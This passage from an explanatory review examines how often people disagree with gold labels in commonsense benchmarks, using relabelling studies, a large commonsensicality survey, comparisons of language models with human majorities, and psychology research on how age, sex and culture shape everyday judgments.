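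Five ratings are few enough that one person can change the result. In the item about Ash's retaken test, "proud" beat "relieved" by 4.8 to 4.2. The two would have tied if the one person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5.

The gaps were generally small. On average, the gold label's rating was 0.12 below the top rating on Social IQa and 0.10 below it on CommonsenseQA. These averages include the items where the gold label had the top rating, which have a gap of zero. On the mismatched items alone, the gold label must have trailed by about half a point, or a total of two to three points across five people's ratings.

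We can roughly estimate how often chance could put the wrong option first. Suppose individual ratings have an SD of about one point around an option's true average, which fits the agreement Palta and colleagues found on Social IQa. The difference between two options' five-person averages then has an SD of about 0.63.

| True lead of the better option | Chance that the other option comes out ahead |
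|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 points | 35% |
| 0.5 points | 21% |
| 1 point | 6% |
| 2 points | Below 0.1% |

In the study, the top option led the second by 1.10 points on average, with an SD of about 0.8. If only two options compete in each item, these figures imply that chance alone would reverse their order in about 15% of items. That would be about 19 of the 125 items in each benchmark, compared with the 28 observed. A study of this size would therefore produce many mismatches even if the gold label were always the most plausible option.

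The people who voted on complete items also chose the gold label less often on the mismatched ones, so chance is only part of the explanation. But chance and ambiguity are hard to separate. When a question has two good readings, two options may be almost equally plausible, and a single odd rating can decide which comes first. When the top two ratings were closer, the winner also tended to get a smaller share of the votes. The 22.4% is best read as the share of items that are close calls, some of which have a bad gold label. About 20 ratings per option would halve the error and give a clearer figure.

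The nine language models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, did much worse on the mismatched items than on the others. On Social IQa, GPT-4 matched the gold label for 53.8% of the mismatched items and 89.9% of the others. Palta and colleagues suggest that mismatched items add noise to a benchmark, and that its developers could use the ratings to find more reliable items.

### The claim that people contradict a quarter of the labels

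Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) report a larger figure in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They write that relabelling contradicts up to a quarter of the official labels in commonsense benchmarks, citing *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 240 online participants answered 300 items, 30 from each of ten tests.

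Participants answered on a slider from 1 to 100. For a yes-or-no question, 50 or more counted as yes. For questions with several written answers, each answer had its own slider, and the one rated highest counted as the participant's choice. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official label. For 80 items, or 26.7%, fewer than half agreed, which is evidently where the "quarter" comes from.

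Fewer than half is not always a contradiction, though. On a question with four options, the official answer could get 45% of the choices and still be the most popular. The result also depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Options | Expected from guessing | Average agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 44% | 90% |
| Reasoning about others' beliefs (BigToM) | 2 | 50% | 79% |
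| Dark humour | 2 | 50% | 70% |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33% | 69% |
| Irony | 2 | 50% | 68% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 50% | 66% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 50% | 63% |
| Same or different speaker in film dialogue | 2 | 50% | 58% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 25% | 40% |
| Social support | 3 | 33% | 32% |

If agreement within each test roughly follows a bell curve, about 50 of the 80 items come from the last two tests and about six from Social IQa. The items in the last two tests don't resemble questions about packing or picnics. In the social support test, the task is to judge whether a remark is supportive, neutral or unsupportive. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially labelled "unsupportive". Most participants, who could not see the conversation it came from, rated it as more supportive than not.

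The scoring made agreement on that test harder still. A rating from 34 to 66 counted as neutral, so someone who rated a mildly friendly remark 68 contradicted a "neutral" label. Across the ten tests, 57.7% of ratings lay between 20 and 80, a range in which people who answer yes or no are often quite unsure.

The one-quarter figure is therefore a fair summary of ten mixed tests but a poor estimate for everyday commonsense. For Social IQa, the estimate of six items in 30 (20%) is close to the 22.4% Palta and colleagues found with a different method, although 30 items are too few for a precise figure.

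Ying and colleagues report 69% agreement for Social IQa, based on individual answers, while Palta and colleagues report 89%, based on majority votes. If each person had a 69% chance of choosing the gold label on every item, a majority of five would choose it about 82% of the time. Majority votes make a benchmark look less disputed than it is because they leave out the people who were outvoted.

The slider ratings also show that the question format creates some of the disagreement. In one Social IQa item, Jan searches a house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the question is why she did it. The options are "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure", and the second is the gold label. Most participants rated all three as very likely. They largely agreed about Jan's reasons, but anyone who rated "be safe" a few points above the gold label counted as disagreeing with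 the benchmark.

### Slips, moods and settled views

Nguyen and colleagues argue that people are noisy and also hold "genuinely conflicting beliefs" about what is self-evident. They may well be right, but relabelling can't establish this when each person answers each question only once.

Suppose five people split three to two on whether wine belongs at a picnic. Three of them may always say yes and two always say no, or all five may be unsure and each say yes 60% of the time, depending on mood. A single round of answers looks the same in both cases. If the researchers asked again a month later, all five people would repeat their answers in the first case, but each would have only a 52% chance of doing so in the second.

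*Noise* calls this kind of change in one person's judgment "occasion noise". strategy+business gives the example of a radiologist who may read the same mammogram differently on different days. According to a McKinsey Quarterly interview with the book's authors, judges' sentences can vary with the outside temperature. The residual in the noise audit includes both such changes and lasting differences of opinion.

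Kejriwal and colleagues never showed a ComVE worker the same sentence twice, and Palta and colleagues let each annotator rate at most one option per question. These are sensible precautions against people remembering their earlier answers, but they also prevent any check on whether someone would answer the same way again. The designs therefore can't separate disagreement between annotators from inconsistency in one annotator's answers.

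TG-CSR comes closest to testing whether annotators keep to their own answers, because the same six people judged nearly every pairing in two formats. An annotator who rated "wine" a 1 and later marked the statement about wine false probably has a settled view. The published comparison reports how noisy each format was, but not how often individuals changed their answers. Other researchers could count the changes from the released labels, though some would come from the new wording or the loss of the "not sure" option.

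In a later version of their paper, Ying and colleagues added a second slider for confidence. On some items about irony and fantasy, answers clustered at both ends of the scale, and participants were confident in them. Doubt is therefore unlikely to explain the split on those items, but people can be equally confident about two different readings of the same sentence.

None of these studies traced the disagreement to age, sex or culture. Palta and colleagues recruited equal numbers of men and women to reduce the risk of gender-specific bias, but they did not report whether the two groups answered differently. Their American annotators all spoke English as their main language and had at least an undergraduate degree, so the disagreement arose within a fairly narrow group.

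## Large surveys of what people agree is commonsense

Five or six labels per item can show that people disagree, but they reveal little about who disagrees or over what. Whiting and Watts (2024) ran a much larger survey in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. They had 2,046 people each rate 50 claims picked at random from a set of 4,407, so each claim received about 23 ratings.

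Whiting and Watts meant their survey to avoid a circular definition. In *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of reading-group slides about their paper, Liu (2024) describes the circularity as defining common sense as what sensible people agree on, and sensible people as those who have common sense. Whiting and Watts made no assumption about who is sensible and counted everyone's answers equally.

The claims came from seven sources:

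| Source | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants writing about a given topic | 832 | "5 is a lot bigger than 1" |
| Aphorisms from books | 709 | "A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone" |
| ATOMIC | 697 | "If max accepts the job then max intends to to be employed" |
| US political campaign emails | 668 | "Access to healthcare should be available for all without worry of debt" |
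| Online participants completing a sentence | 630 | "If alex sees a bat he will poke the bat" |
| ConceptNet | 581 | "A ball is round" |
| News articles | 290 | "A low covid positivity rate should allow for restrictions to be loosened" |

ATOMIC and ConceptNet, which were used to build Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, supplied 29% of the claims. Another 38% came from news, campaign emails and aphorisms, sources that benchmark developers would mostly avoid. People therefore probably agree less about the full set of claims than about the items in a typical benchmark.

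Nguyen and colleagues, who reused the survey data, report that the participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, who took part in September 2022. Of the 2,141 people recruited, all but ten were from the United States. The 2,046 whose answers counted had an average age of 44; 51% were women, 81% were white, and 62% had at least a four-year degree.

For each claim, participants said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers left "other people" undefined, so one participant might have pictured the whole country and another their own town.

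According to Liu, participants also said whether they considered each claim common sense. The main score does not use this answer, so someone who always takes wine to picnics but considers it a matter of taste would still raise the score of a claim recommending wine.

### Consensus, awareness and commonsensicality

Each claim gets three scores:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

awareness = share who correctly predict the majority's view

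commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is 0% when people split evenly and 100% when they are unanimous. For example, 22 people rated the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country". Nineteen agreed with it, and 21 expected most others to agree:

- Consensus is 2 × (19/22 − 0.5), or 73%.
- Awareness is 21/22, or 95%.
- Commonsensicality is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%.

"Eighty percent of success is showing up" scored much lower. Only 12 of 21 people agreed with it, so its consensus score is 14%. Even if all 21 had correctly predicted the majority view, its commonsensicality would have been at most 38%.

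Because the two scores are multiplied, a claim that everyone privately accepted but nobody expected others to accept would score zero. Rejection counts as much as acceptance, so the claim about Alex poking the bat would score 100% if everyone disagreed with it and expected others to disagree too.

The median claim scored 70%. If awareness was between 80% and 100%, roughly 75% to 81% of people would give the same answer about a claim with that score. Two people picked at random would then disagree about it 31% to 38% of the time, compared with about 18% for the ComVE sentences. The campaign emails and aphorisms may explain much of the difference.

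People also get a commonsensicality score, which is the geometric mean of how often their own answers match the majority's and how often they correctly predict the majority's answer. Someone who sides with the majority on 38 of 50 claims and predicts it correctly on 42 scores √(0.76 × 0.84), or 80%, close to the median of 79%. That median is not comparable with the 70% for claims, because a person who answered by tossing a coin would score about 50%, while a claim that split people evenly would score close to zero.

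### Which claims people agree on

Claims that online workers had classed as facts scored 9.38 points higher on average than those classed as opinions (95% confidence interval 7.72 to 10.93). The gap is modest. If awareness stays at 90%, the score rises from 65% to 74% when the majority grows from about 73% of people to about 80%.

Part of the gap also follows from the definitions. Nguyen and colleagues describe an opinion as something that some people might think is true and others might not. A claim that visibly divides people is therefore more likely to be classed as an opinion.

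Claims about the physical world, such as "Plants cannot survive without light", also scored higher than claims about social life, and literal claims scored higher than figures of speech. The social category included beliefs, preferences and rules made by people, and had twice as many claims as the physical category. The lower scores for social claims fit Palta and colleagues' finding of lower agreement on Social IQa than on CommonsenseQA.

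Scores also varied by topic. Liu's slides list technology, natural science and geography among the topics with higher scores, and philosophy, social science and religion among those with lower ones. *How "Common" is Common Sense?*, a project page from CSSLab, Watts's research group at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that people systematically overestimated how many others shared a religious belief, while their estimates for technical claims were almost exactly right on average. A question writer who overestimates agreement in the same way could build a religious assumption into an item without expecting anyone to object.

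"Wine is a good thing to bring to a picnic" would presumably count as a social claim and an opinion, both of which draw less agreement. Upbringing also seems most likely to matter for these kinds of claim, but the scores do not show whether it causes the lower agreement.

### How shared beliefs shrink as groups grow

People may agree on most individual claims and still share few complete sets of beliefs. Whiting and Watts measured this with what they call pq common sense, which a group has if at least a fraction p of its members give the same answers to at least a fraction q of the claims.

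Measuring this directly would require every person to rate every claim, which would take about nine million ratings. The survey had about 102,300, roughly 1% of that. As CSSLab explains, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the missing answers from the ratings, the participants' demographic details and the features of each claim. The model predicted both whether a person would agree with a claim and whether that person would expect others to agree. The researchers then searched for the largest groups of people with identical answers.

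Liu reports that about 8% of people shared a quarter of a sample of 50 claims, and almost nobody shared half. According to the slides, even these figures are probably too high, because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

The numbers sound bleaker than they are. Sharing a quarter of 50 claims means giving the same answers to about 13 of them, and small disagreements add up quickly. The table shows the share of people who would side with the majority on every claim in a set, if each person's answers to different claims were unrelated:

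| Majority on each claim | One claim | 13 claims | 25 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 51% | 28% |
| 90% | 90% | 25% | 7% |
| 82% | 82% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 75% | 75% | 2% | 0.1% |

A majority of about 82% on each claim is enough to produce the reported 8%, so the figure can fall sharply even when people agree fairly strongly on individual questions.

Penn Today, the university's news service, reports that larger groups held fewer beliefs in common. This is to some extent inevitable, since adding a person to a group can never increase the number of beliefs that everyone in it shares.

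For benchmarks, majority agreement on single questions matters more than the pq result, because each item has its own gold label. The pq result is more relevant to people who write whole sets of questions. A handful of writers produced most of CommonsenseQA, and probably very few readers would agree with any one of these writers on every answer the writer found obvious.

### Age, sex and the score

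Whiting and Watts found that neither age nor sex predicted how commonsensical a person was. Whiting told Penn Today that education and political leaning made no significant difference either, and Liu's slides add income and cultural background to the list.

Social perceptiveness did predict the score. Participants took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Those who did better tended to have higher commonsensicality, which makes sense because half of that score is based on predicting other people's views. Liu also lists critical reasoning as a predictor. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers.

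About 1,050 women and 990 men took part, so the result for sex is unlikely to be due to a small sample. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a true gap of 1.5 points between the sexes would very likely have shown up.

But equal scores do not mean equal answers. Here is an invented example with two age groups of the same size:

| Claim | Younger people who agree | Older people who agree | Everyone who agrees |
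|---|---|---|---|
| Wine is a good thing to bring to a picnic | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Travellers should pack a paper map | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Average match with the majority | 65% | 65% | |

The majority accepts both claims. Younger people are more likely to reject the one about the map, and older people the one about the wine, so both groups match the majority 65% of the time. If their predictions are equally accurate, their commonsensicality will be the same, and age will appear to make no difference, even though the two groups are 50 percentage points apart on each claim.

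One of the campaign-email claims describes abolishing the police as an extreme stance taken by Democrats. Democrats and Republicans probably answer it differently. Political leaning can affect answers to claims like this without having a significant effect on a score averaged over 50 mixed claims.

CSSLab's article on the study blurs this distinction by reporting that what people believed to be common sense varied little across demographics such as race and political leaning. The finding supports only the narrower conclusion that people in different groups matched the overall majority about equally often. It does not test the TG-CSR developers' guess that age, sex and culture explained their disputes over suitcases, because that guess was about particular answers.

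Researchers could use the survey data to test the guess for age and sex, but they would have to pool many claims. A typical claim has about 12 ratings from women and 11 from men. If three-quarters of people agree with it, the difference between the sexes has a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. One way to pool claims would be to remove age and sex from the model that predicted the missing answers and see how much worse its predictions became.

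The survey is much less informative about culture, because nearly everyone in it lived in the United States. The researchers have since opened a version to the public, and Penn reports that it attracted over 100,000 visitors in its first week in 2024. *Quantifying Common Sense* (2024), a student project from the Penn Undergraduate Research Mentoring Program, set out to add more languages and reach people outside Western countries.

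### Why two halves of the sample correlated at only 0.60

Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the 2,046 participants into two random halves and calculated every claim's commonsensicality separately in each half. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.60. They take this moderate figure as evidence that people's commonsense beliefs vary.

Much of it comes from the small number of raters, since each half had only 11 or 12 ratings per claim. If exactly three-quarters of Americans agree with a claim, its true consensus is 50%. In a random group of 12 people, nine would agree on average, but there is about a one-in-six chance that 11 or more would, and the same chance that seven or fewer would. The consensus is 83% with 11 and 17% with seven, so the two halves can produce very different scores for the same claim.

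A correlation of 0.60 between halves means that about 60% of the variation in the half-sample scores reflects lasting differences between claims, and about 40% is chance. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, estimates what would happen with more raters:

new correlation = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the original correlation and k is the factor by which the number of raters increases. The results are rough because commonsensicality is not a simple average.

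| Raters per claim in each group | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| About 12 | 0.60 |
| 23 | 0.75 |
| 46 | 0.86 |
| 230 | 0.97 |

With 230 raters in each group, the two sets of scores would be nearly identical, although people would disagree as much as before. A claim that splits the country 60 to 40 would split both groups about 60 to 40. The correlation measures how precisely the survey scored each claim. Disagreement affects it only indirectly, through sampling error, which would be zero if everyone gave the same answer.

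The correlation also doesn't show whether age, sex or culture matters, because random halves have much the same mix of people. A more informative test would put younger people in one group and older people in the other. If the two groups' scores correlated at clearly less than 0.60, with the same number of raters per claim, the groups would differ over which claims are commonsensical. This test could still miss some differences, because a claim that one group accepts and the other rejects by the same margin has the same consensus in both.

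### Thirty-five language models scored against people

In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study, Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the survey's two questions and scored the answers against the human majority. The models are old by now. Thirty-four came out between October 2022 and June 2024, and the other, GPT-5, came out in August 2025.

| Model | Released | Matches the majority | Predicts the majority | Commonsensicality |
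|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 72.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |

Mixtral-8x22B did best of the 35 models, outscoring 64.5% of the human participants on the claims each person had rated. Twenty-five of the models fell below the human median. People had a small advantage because their own votes helped decide the majority. When the researchers gave each model a vote too, most scores rose by one or two points and the ranking hardly changed.

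Within a family of models, larger ones usually scored higher, by 8.6 points on average for a tenfold increase in size. But the small Mistral-7B beat GPT-5. One reason is that GPT-5 predicted the majority's view more often than it agreed with it. A model, like a person, scores lower for disagreeing with most Americans even when it predicts their view correctly. On average, the models' own answers differed from their predictions of the majority's view about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. GPT-5 was also at some disadvantage because the researchers told it to answer without explaining or reasoning.

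These scores had little to do with results on a conventional benchmark. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option questions about elementary science, GPT-4o scored 96.6% and the small model OLMo-7B scored 22.2%, slightly below chance. But their commonsensicality scores were close, at 75.2% and 72.7%. Choosing the official answer and agreeing with ordinary people are evidently different skills, at least when the questions are about science and the claims include political slogans.

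The researchers also tested whether a model could stand in for a whole population. If a model answered yes with 70% probability, they treated this as 70% of an imaginary group saying yes, and calculated each claim's commonsensicality from these percentages. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.41 to 0.43, while GPT-4o's correlated at only 0.13. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, so their imaginary populations were nearly unanimous about claims that divide real people.

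Nguyen and colleagues compare these correlations with the 0.60 between halves of the human sample, which makes the models look closer to people than they are. The model correlations use results from all 23 or so raters per claim, which are more precise than results from half of them. With that many raters, a model that predicted each claim's true score perfectly would reach a correlation of about 0.87. Even all 35 models combined explained only 36% of the variation in the human scores, about half of what a perfect predictor could. A developer who wanted to know which questions divide people would have learned more by asking a couple of dozen people than by using the models.

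## Do age and sex predict different everyday answers?

Whiting and Watts found that neither age nor sex predicted commonsensicality scores, but either could still predict particular answers, such as what to pack and in what order. Psychologists have studied similar questions since the 1970s by asking people to list the steps of everyday routines or to judge which things are good examples of a category.

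### Listing the steps of a routine

A script is a person's remembered sequence of steps in a routine activity, such as eating in a restaurant. Schank and Abelson, who proposed the idea in 1977, thought that people use scripts to fill in what a story leaves out. If John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, pays and leaves, readers assume that he ate. In this theory, people acquire hundreds of scripts from their culture and add variations of their own.

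To find out how much of a script people share, Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked 161 Stanford students to list about 20 things people generally do in one of five routines. They then split the students for each routine in half and compared how often each half mentioned each action.

| Routine | Students | Actions mentioned | Mentioned by one student only | Correlation between halves |
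|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 33 | 730 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Lecture | 32 | 704 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Getting up | 35 | 770 | 26 | 0.87 |
| Grocery shopping | 37 | 814 | 26 | 0.85 |
| Doctor's visit | 24 | 528 | 36 | 0.80 |

Hardly any action came from only one student. The totals may be calculations rather than raw counts, because they come to exactly 22 actions per student in four of the five routines. But even if the totals are somewhat off, the students clearly listed many of the same steps.

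Two students' lists could still differ considerably. An action counted as shared if two of the 33 students who wrote about restaurants mentioned it, and it entered the published script if a quarter did. Only the most popular actions, such as ordering, eating and paying, appeared on more than half of the lists. If 60% of people list a step, two people picked at random will differ over whether to include it 48% of the time. Some of these differences are trivial, since a student who leaves out "look at menu" probably still thinks of it as part of a restaurant visit.

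A second experiment shows more clearly how stable group results can hide individual differences. Thirty students read ten short stories about routines and marked where each part ended. For the restaurant story, the marks from the two halves of the group correlated at 0.98. Yet only 20 of the 30 students marked the most popular boundary, after the customer sits down. The correlation was high largely because both halves left the same places unmarked.

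People can also agree easily on the sequence of a restaurant visit, because customers have to order before they eat. Six items can go into a suitcase in 720 different sequences. Getting up is a closer comparison to packing, since people can shower, dress and eat breakfast in several orders. In the students' usual sequence, brushing teeth came after breakfast, which some people would consider the wrong way round. Bower and colleagues report that people largely agreed on the order of actions, but give no figure for this agreement in the listing experiment.

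The wording of the task also affected how much the students agreed. When the researchers first asked for a "completely common, boring story", the replies varied a good deal, and some students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. Agreement improved when the researchers asked what people generally do. A student who never eats breakfast can still list it as a normal part of the morning. Questions about what people usually do will therefore probably divide annotators less than questions about what is best.

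### Groceries, checkbooks and age

All the lists came from students, whom Bower and colleagues call a homogeneous group, so they provide little evidence about age. Rosen and colleagues compared young and older adults in 2003. According to Smith, Newberry and Bailey (2020), in *Differential effects of knowledge and aging on the encoding and retrieval*, young adults listed more of the common steps for several activities, while older adults tended to list more unusual ones. Grocery shopping and getting ready for work showed some of the largest gaps.

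Smith and colleagues also looked for activities where the gap ran the other way. They compared 20 young adults, with an average age of about 19, and 20 older adults, with an average age of about 69. Each person's score was the share of an activity's common steps that they listed:

| Activity | Young adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 55% | 46% |
| Getting ready for work or school | 48% | 41% |
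| Planting a pot of flowers | 34% | 43% |
| Balancing a checkbook | 18% | 43% |

The checkbook gap exists because many of today's students have never balanced a checkbook, which means keeping a record of payments and comparing it with the bank's. They may know no more about it when they are 69, in which case the gap comes from when people were born rather than how old they are. Retirement could explain the gap in getting ready for work, since many 69-year-olds no longer do it every morning.

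Based on the published test statistics, age explained roughly 7% to 9% of the variation in scores for grocery shopping and getting ready, and closer to 20% for flowers and the checkbook. These estimates assume that all 40 people listed the steps for all four activities. They probably exaggerate the effect among adults generally, because the study left out middle-aged adults and the researchers chose activities that separated the groups. The evidence for the shopping and getting-ready gaps is also weak (p = 0.08 and 0.05).

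Familiarity mattered again when people watched videos of everyday activities and pressed a button whenever one part ended and another began. In *Semantic knowledge attenuates age-related differences in event segmentation and episodic memory*, Pitts, Smith and colleagues (2021) combined three such experiments with about 150 people. Older adults divided the videos less conventionally than young adults only when the activity was unfamiliar to them, such as installing a printer or setting up a games console. They did about as well as young adults on videos involving flowers or a checkbook.

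*Knowledge guides attention to goal-relevant information in older adults* reports the same kind of experiment. On activities familiar to the young, young adults scored 0.21 for agreement with other people's divisions and older adults scored 0.12. On activities familiar to older people, the scores were 0.21 and 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups' overall scores for listing the steps of activities did not clearly differ either.

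Older people can be more conventional than younger people in their answers. In *Life scripts across age groups*, adolescents, young adults and older adults listed the seven most important events that a typical newborn would experience in a lifetime. The three groups' lists overlapped substantially, and the older adults' lists were the most typical. The task was about a whole life rather than a routine, but the result makes it unlikely that people's answers generally become odder with age.

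Personal habits also change with age in more than one direction. In *Development and Validation of a Daily Habit Scale*, age had a correlation of only −0.14 with the overall strength of people's daily habits, which amounts to about 2% of the variation. But the figures for particular kinds of habit were quite different:

| Kind of habit | Correlation with age | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Common daily activities | 0.48 | 23% |
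| Household activities | 0.15 | 2% |
| Sport | 0.04 | Near zero |
| Technology and internet use | −0.18 | 3% |
| Leisure | −0.36 | 13% |

Older people had stronger habits in common daily activities but weaker ones in leisure, and these differences partly cancelled out in the total score. The scale measures only how strong a person's habits are, and someone who always packs shoes first may not care how anyone else packs.

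### Tasks more familiar to men or to women

The evidence on sex is thinner. In *Gender Differences in Performance of Script Analysis by Older Adults*, Helmes, Bush and colleagues (2006) gave 26 older adults scripts for stereotypically male and female tasks. Men and women each tended to make fewer impossible errors on the script typical of their own sex, but the pattern was not statistically significant. It appeared again, with significant interactions, in a second study of 50 older and 50 younger adults that also included a script with neutral familiarity. Helmes and colleagues concluded that such tests should use tasks equally familiar to both sexes.

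They measured errors, which differ from unusual preferences. Putting the suitcase in the car before packing the clothes would be a mistake, while packing the shirts before the shoes is a choice. The studies do suggest that sex, like age, can matter through practice. Someone who packs for three children before every holiday will probably have firmer views about suitcases than someone who packs only for themselves, and in many families the person packing for the children is the mother.

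In the Stanford lists, at least a quarter of the students who described getting up included shaving, which men and women probably mention at different rates. Bower and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, so the published script may not describe a typical morning for either sex.

### What belongs in a suitcase

Choosing what to bring to a picnic depends more on what counts as a good example of picnic food than on the order of steps. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people put together to reach a goal. His examples include "things to pack in a suitcase" and "things to take on a camping trip". The members of such a category may have little else in common, whereas members of an ordinary category, such as birds, tend to resemble one another. For example, a dog and a blanket both belong to "things to take from one's home during a fire".

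Barsalou's experiments used categories such as "things that can float", "times to write a term paper" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia", but not the suitcase category. In one experiment, 12 students looked at six possible members of each of eight categories and circled those they thought belonged. An agreement score of 1 meant that all 12 made the same decision, and 0 meant a six-to-six split.

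The students agreed on most items. Barsalou had expected eight to be borderline, including moving to Reno to escape the Mafia in Las Vegas. Five of the eight divided people, with an average score of 0.17, equivalent to a seven-to-five split. The other items in the same categories averaged 0.96. Wine at a picnic may be a similar borderline case, where people who agree about the blanket and the hammer split almost evenly on the wine.

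The students also ranked the six items in each category from best to worst. The average correlation between two students' rankings was 0.87 across all the items, but only 0.54 among the clear members. The students could easily tell good examples from bad ones, but found it much harder to choose the best of several good ones. People face the harder task when a multiple-choice question about picnic food has two sensible options.

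Another experiment compared goal-based categories with ordinary ones such as fruit and furniture:

| | Ordinary categories | Goal-based categories |
|---|---|---|
| Different examples named by 20 students | 20 | 37 |
| Students who named the most popular example | 84% | 56% |
| Average correlation between two people's ratings | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The 20 students each named the first four examples that came to mind, and their answers varied far more for goal-based categories than for categories like fruit. But when 12 other students rated a set list of examples, they agreed about as well on both kinds. Answers may vary more partly because there are more things that can float than there are kinds of fruit. Barsalou preferred another explanation, that people have had less practice thinking of examples for a goal.

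His results suggest another reading of the suitcase dispute, in which people can disagree more about what to write down than about what is acceptable. The TG-CSR developers noticed their differences while writing questions, when they had to think of things to pack. One person might think of a raincoat and another of a phone charger, and each might readily accept the other's suggestion.

Age can hardly explain the disagreement in these experiments, because the participants were undergraduates who probably differed in age by only a few years. Barsalou did not compare men and women, so sex may have contributed.

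### Asking the same person again

People sometimes change their own answers to borderline questions. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 college students judged whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, in two separate sessions. They agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. On intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with one another and often changed their answers in the second session.

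In the second session, a month after the first, the students still matched their own earlier decisions considerably more often than they matched other students' decisions, so their disagreement was partly lasting and partly a matter of mood or chance. Age and sex could help explain only the lasting part, because they hardly change in a month.

The same is probably true of disputed benchmark items. Collecting only one answer from each person, as the relabelling studies do, will therefore understate the share of lasting differences that age and sex explain.

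### Why a question writer may not notice

Bower and colleagues faced a practical problem that benchmark developers share. They needed stories about 27 activities for a later memory experiment, and surveying students about what was typical would have taken about 30 people per activity. Instead, one of the researchers and a colleague each listed common actions, compared their lists and settled on a compromise. This method is quick and usually sensible, but agreement between two colleagues shows only that both of them find a step obvious.

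Other people will often agree with even an unusual answer. In the Stanford study, almost every action one student listed also occurred to at least one other. A CommonsenseQA question needed support from only one of its two checkers. If each checker had a one-in-four chance of sharing the writer's view, at least one would share it 44% of the time.

Averages can also make people look more alike than they are, so a developer who sees only averages could easily conclude that nearly everyone thinks the same way. *Barsalou* (2012), a reader's notes on a 1987 chapter by Barsalou, describes his objection to earlier reports of correlations around 0.90 in judgments of typical examples. Those figures came from comparing group averages, while the correlation between individuals was typically about 0.50. The two figures are compatible because, by the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of two groups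 of 12 will correlate at 0.92 if individuals correlate at 0.50.

### How much age and sex could explain

Psychology gives reasons to expect some differences in everyday answers by age and sex, mostly where one group has more practice. It doesn't show how much these differences contribute to disagreement among annotators, and the relabelling studies did not report comparing labels by age or sex.

A real difference between two groups can leave most disagreement unexplained. In this invented example, equal numbers of women and men say whether wine is a good thing to bring to a picnic. In every row, 55% of all respondents say yes.

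| Women who say yes | Men who say yes | Two people of the same sex disagree | A woman and a man disagree | Variation explained by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| 75% | 35% | 42% | 58% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 25% | 74% | 49% |

The last column uses this formula:

variation explained = (half the gap between the groups)² ÷ (share who say yes × share who say no)

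If women and men differ by ten percentage points in how often they choose an answer, sex explains only about 1% of the variation in answers (0.05² ÷ (0.55 × 0.45), where 0.05 is half the gap). Knowing someone's sex would be almost useless for predicting their answer. Even with a gap of 40 points, split 70% to 30%, two women or two men would disagree 42% of the time.

Detecting a small gap also takes many people. To have an 80% chance of finding the ten-point gap on a single question, researchers would need about 390 women and 390 men. For the 40-point gap, they would need a little over 20 of each. Five or six annotators per item are far too few in either case.

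Researchers need fewer people per question if they combine many questions, but comparing how often women and men say yes overall would detect only a general tendency to say yes. In most of the TG-CSR sets, such tendencies explained at most about 6% of the disagreement. Any larger effect of age or sex would have to vary by question, for example if women were more willing to bring wine and men were more willing to bring a radio.

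A predictive model like the one for the survey data could detect such effects. Suppose a model given only the question predicts 80% of hidden labels correctly. Adding each annotator's age and sex, and letting their effects differ between questions, raises this to 81%. Also adding the annotator's answers to other questions raises it to 86%. Age and sex would account for one of the six points gained from information about the annotator, and the other five would reflect personal habit, culture or anything else that the answers reveal.

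Researchers could compare the 80% and 86% models on the labels the TG-CSR team released, but could not test the 81% model because those labels don't include personal details.

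## The same questions in different countries and regions

The third factor in the TG-CSR developers' explanation was cultural background. The relabelling studies and the large survey of claims provide little evidence about it, because nearly all the participants whose country is known lived in the United States. Other researchers have asked people everyday questions in several countries, or in several regions of one country. They use the term cultural commonsense for knowledge that is widely shared within one group and different in another.

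### Susu boxes and piggy banks

*Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (Acquaye, An and Rudinger, 2024) compares Ghana with the United States. Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, picked 200 questions whose gold label she expected Ghanaians to reject. They came from three benchmarks built in the US: 77 from CommonsenseQA, 53 from Social IQa and 70 from PIQA. The researchers then wrote a Ghanaian and an American version of each question, changing "coins", for example, to "pesewas" for Ghana and "pennies" for the US.

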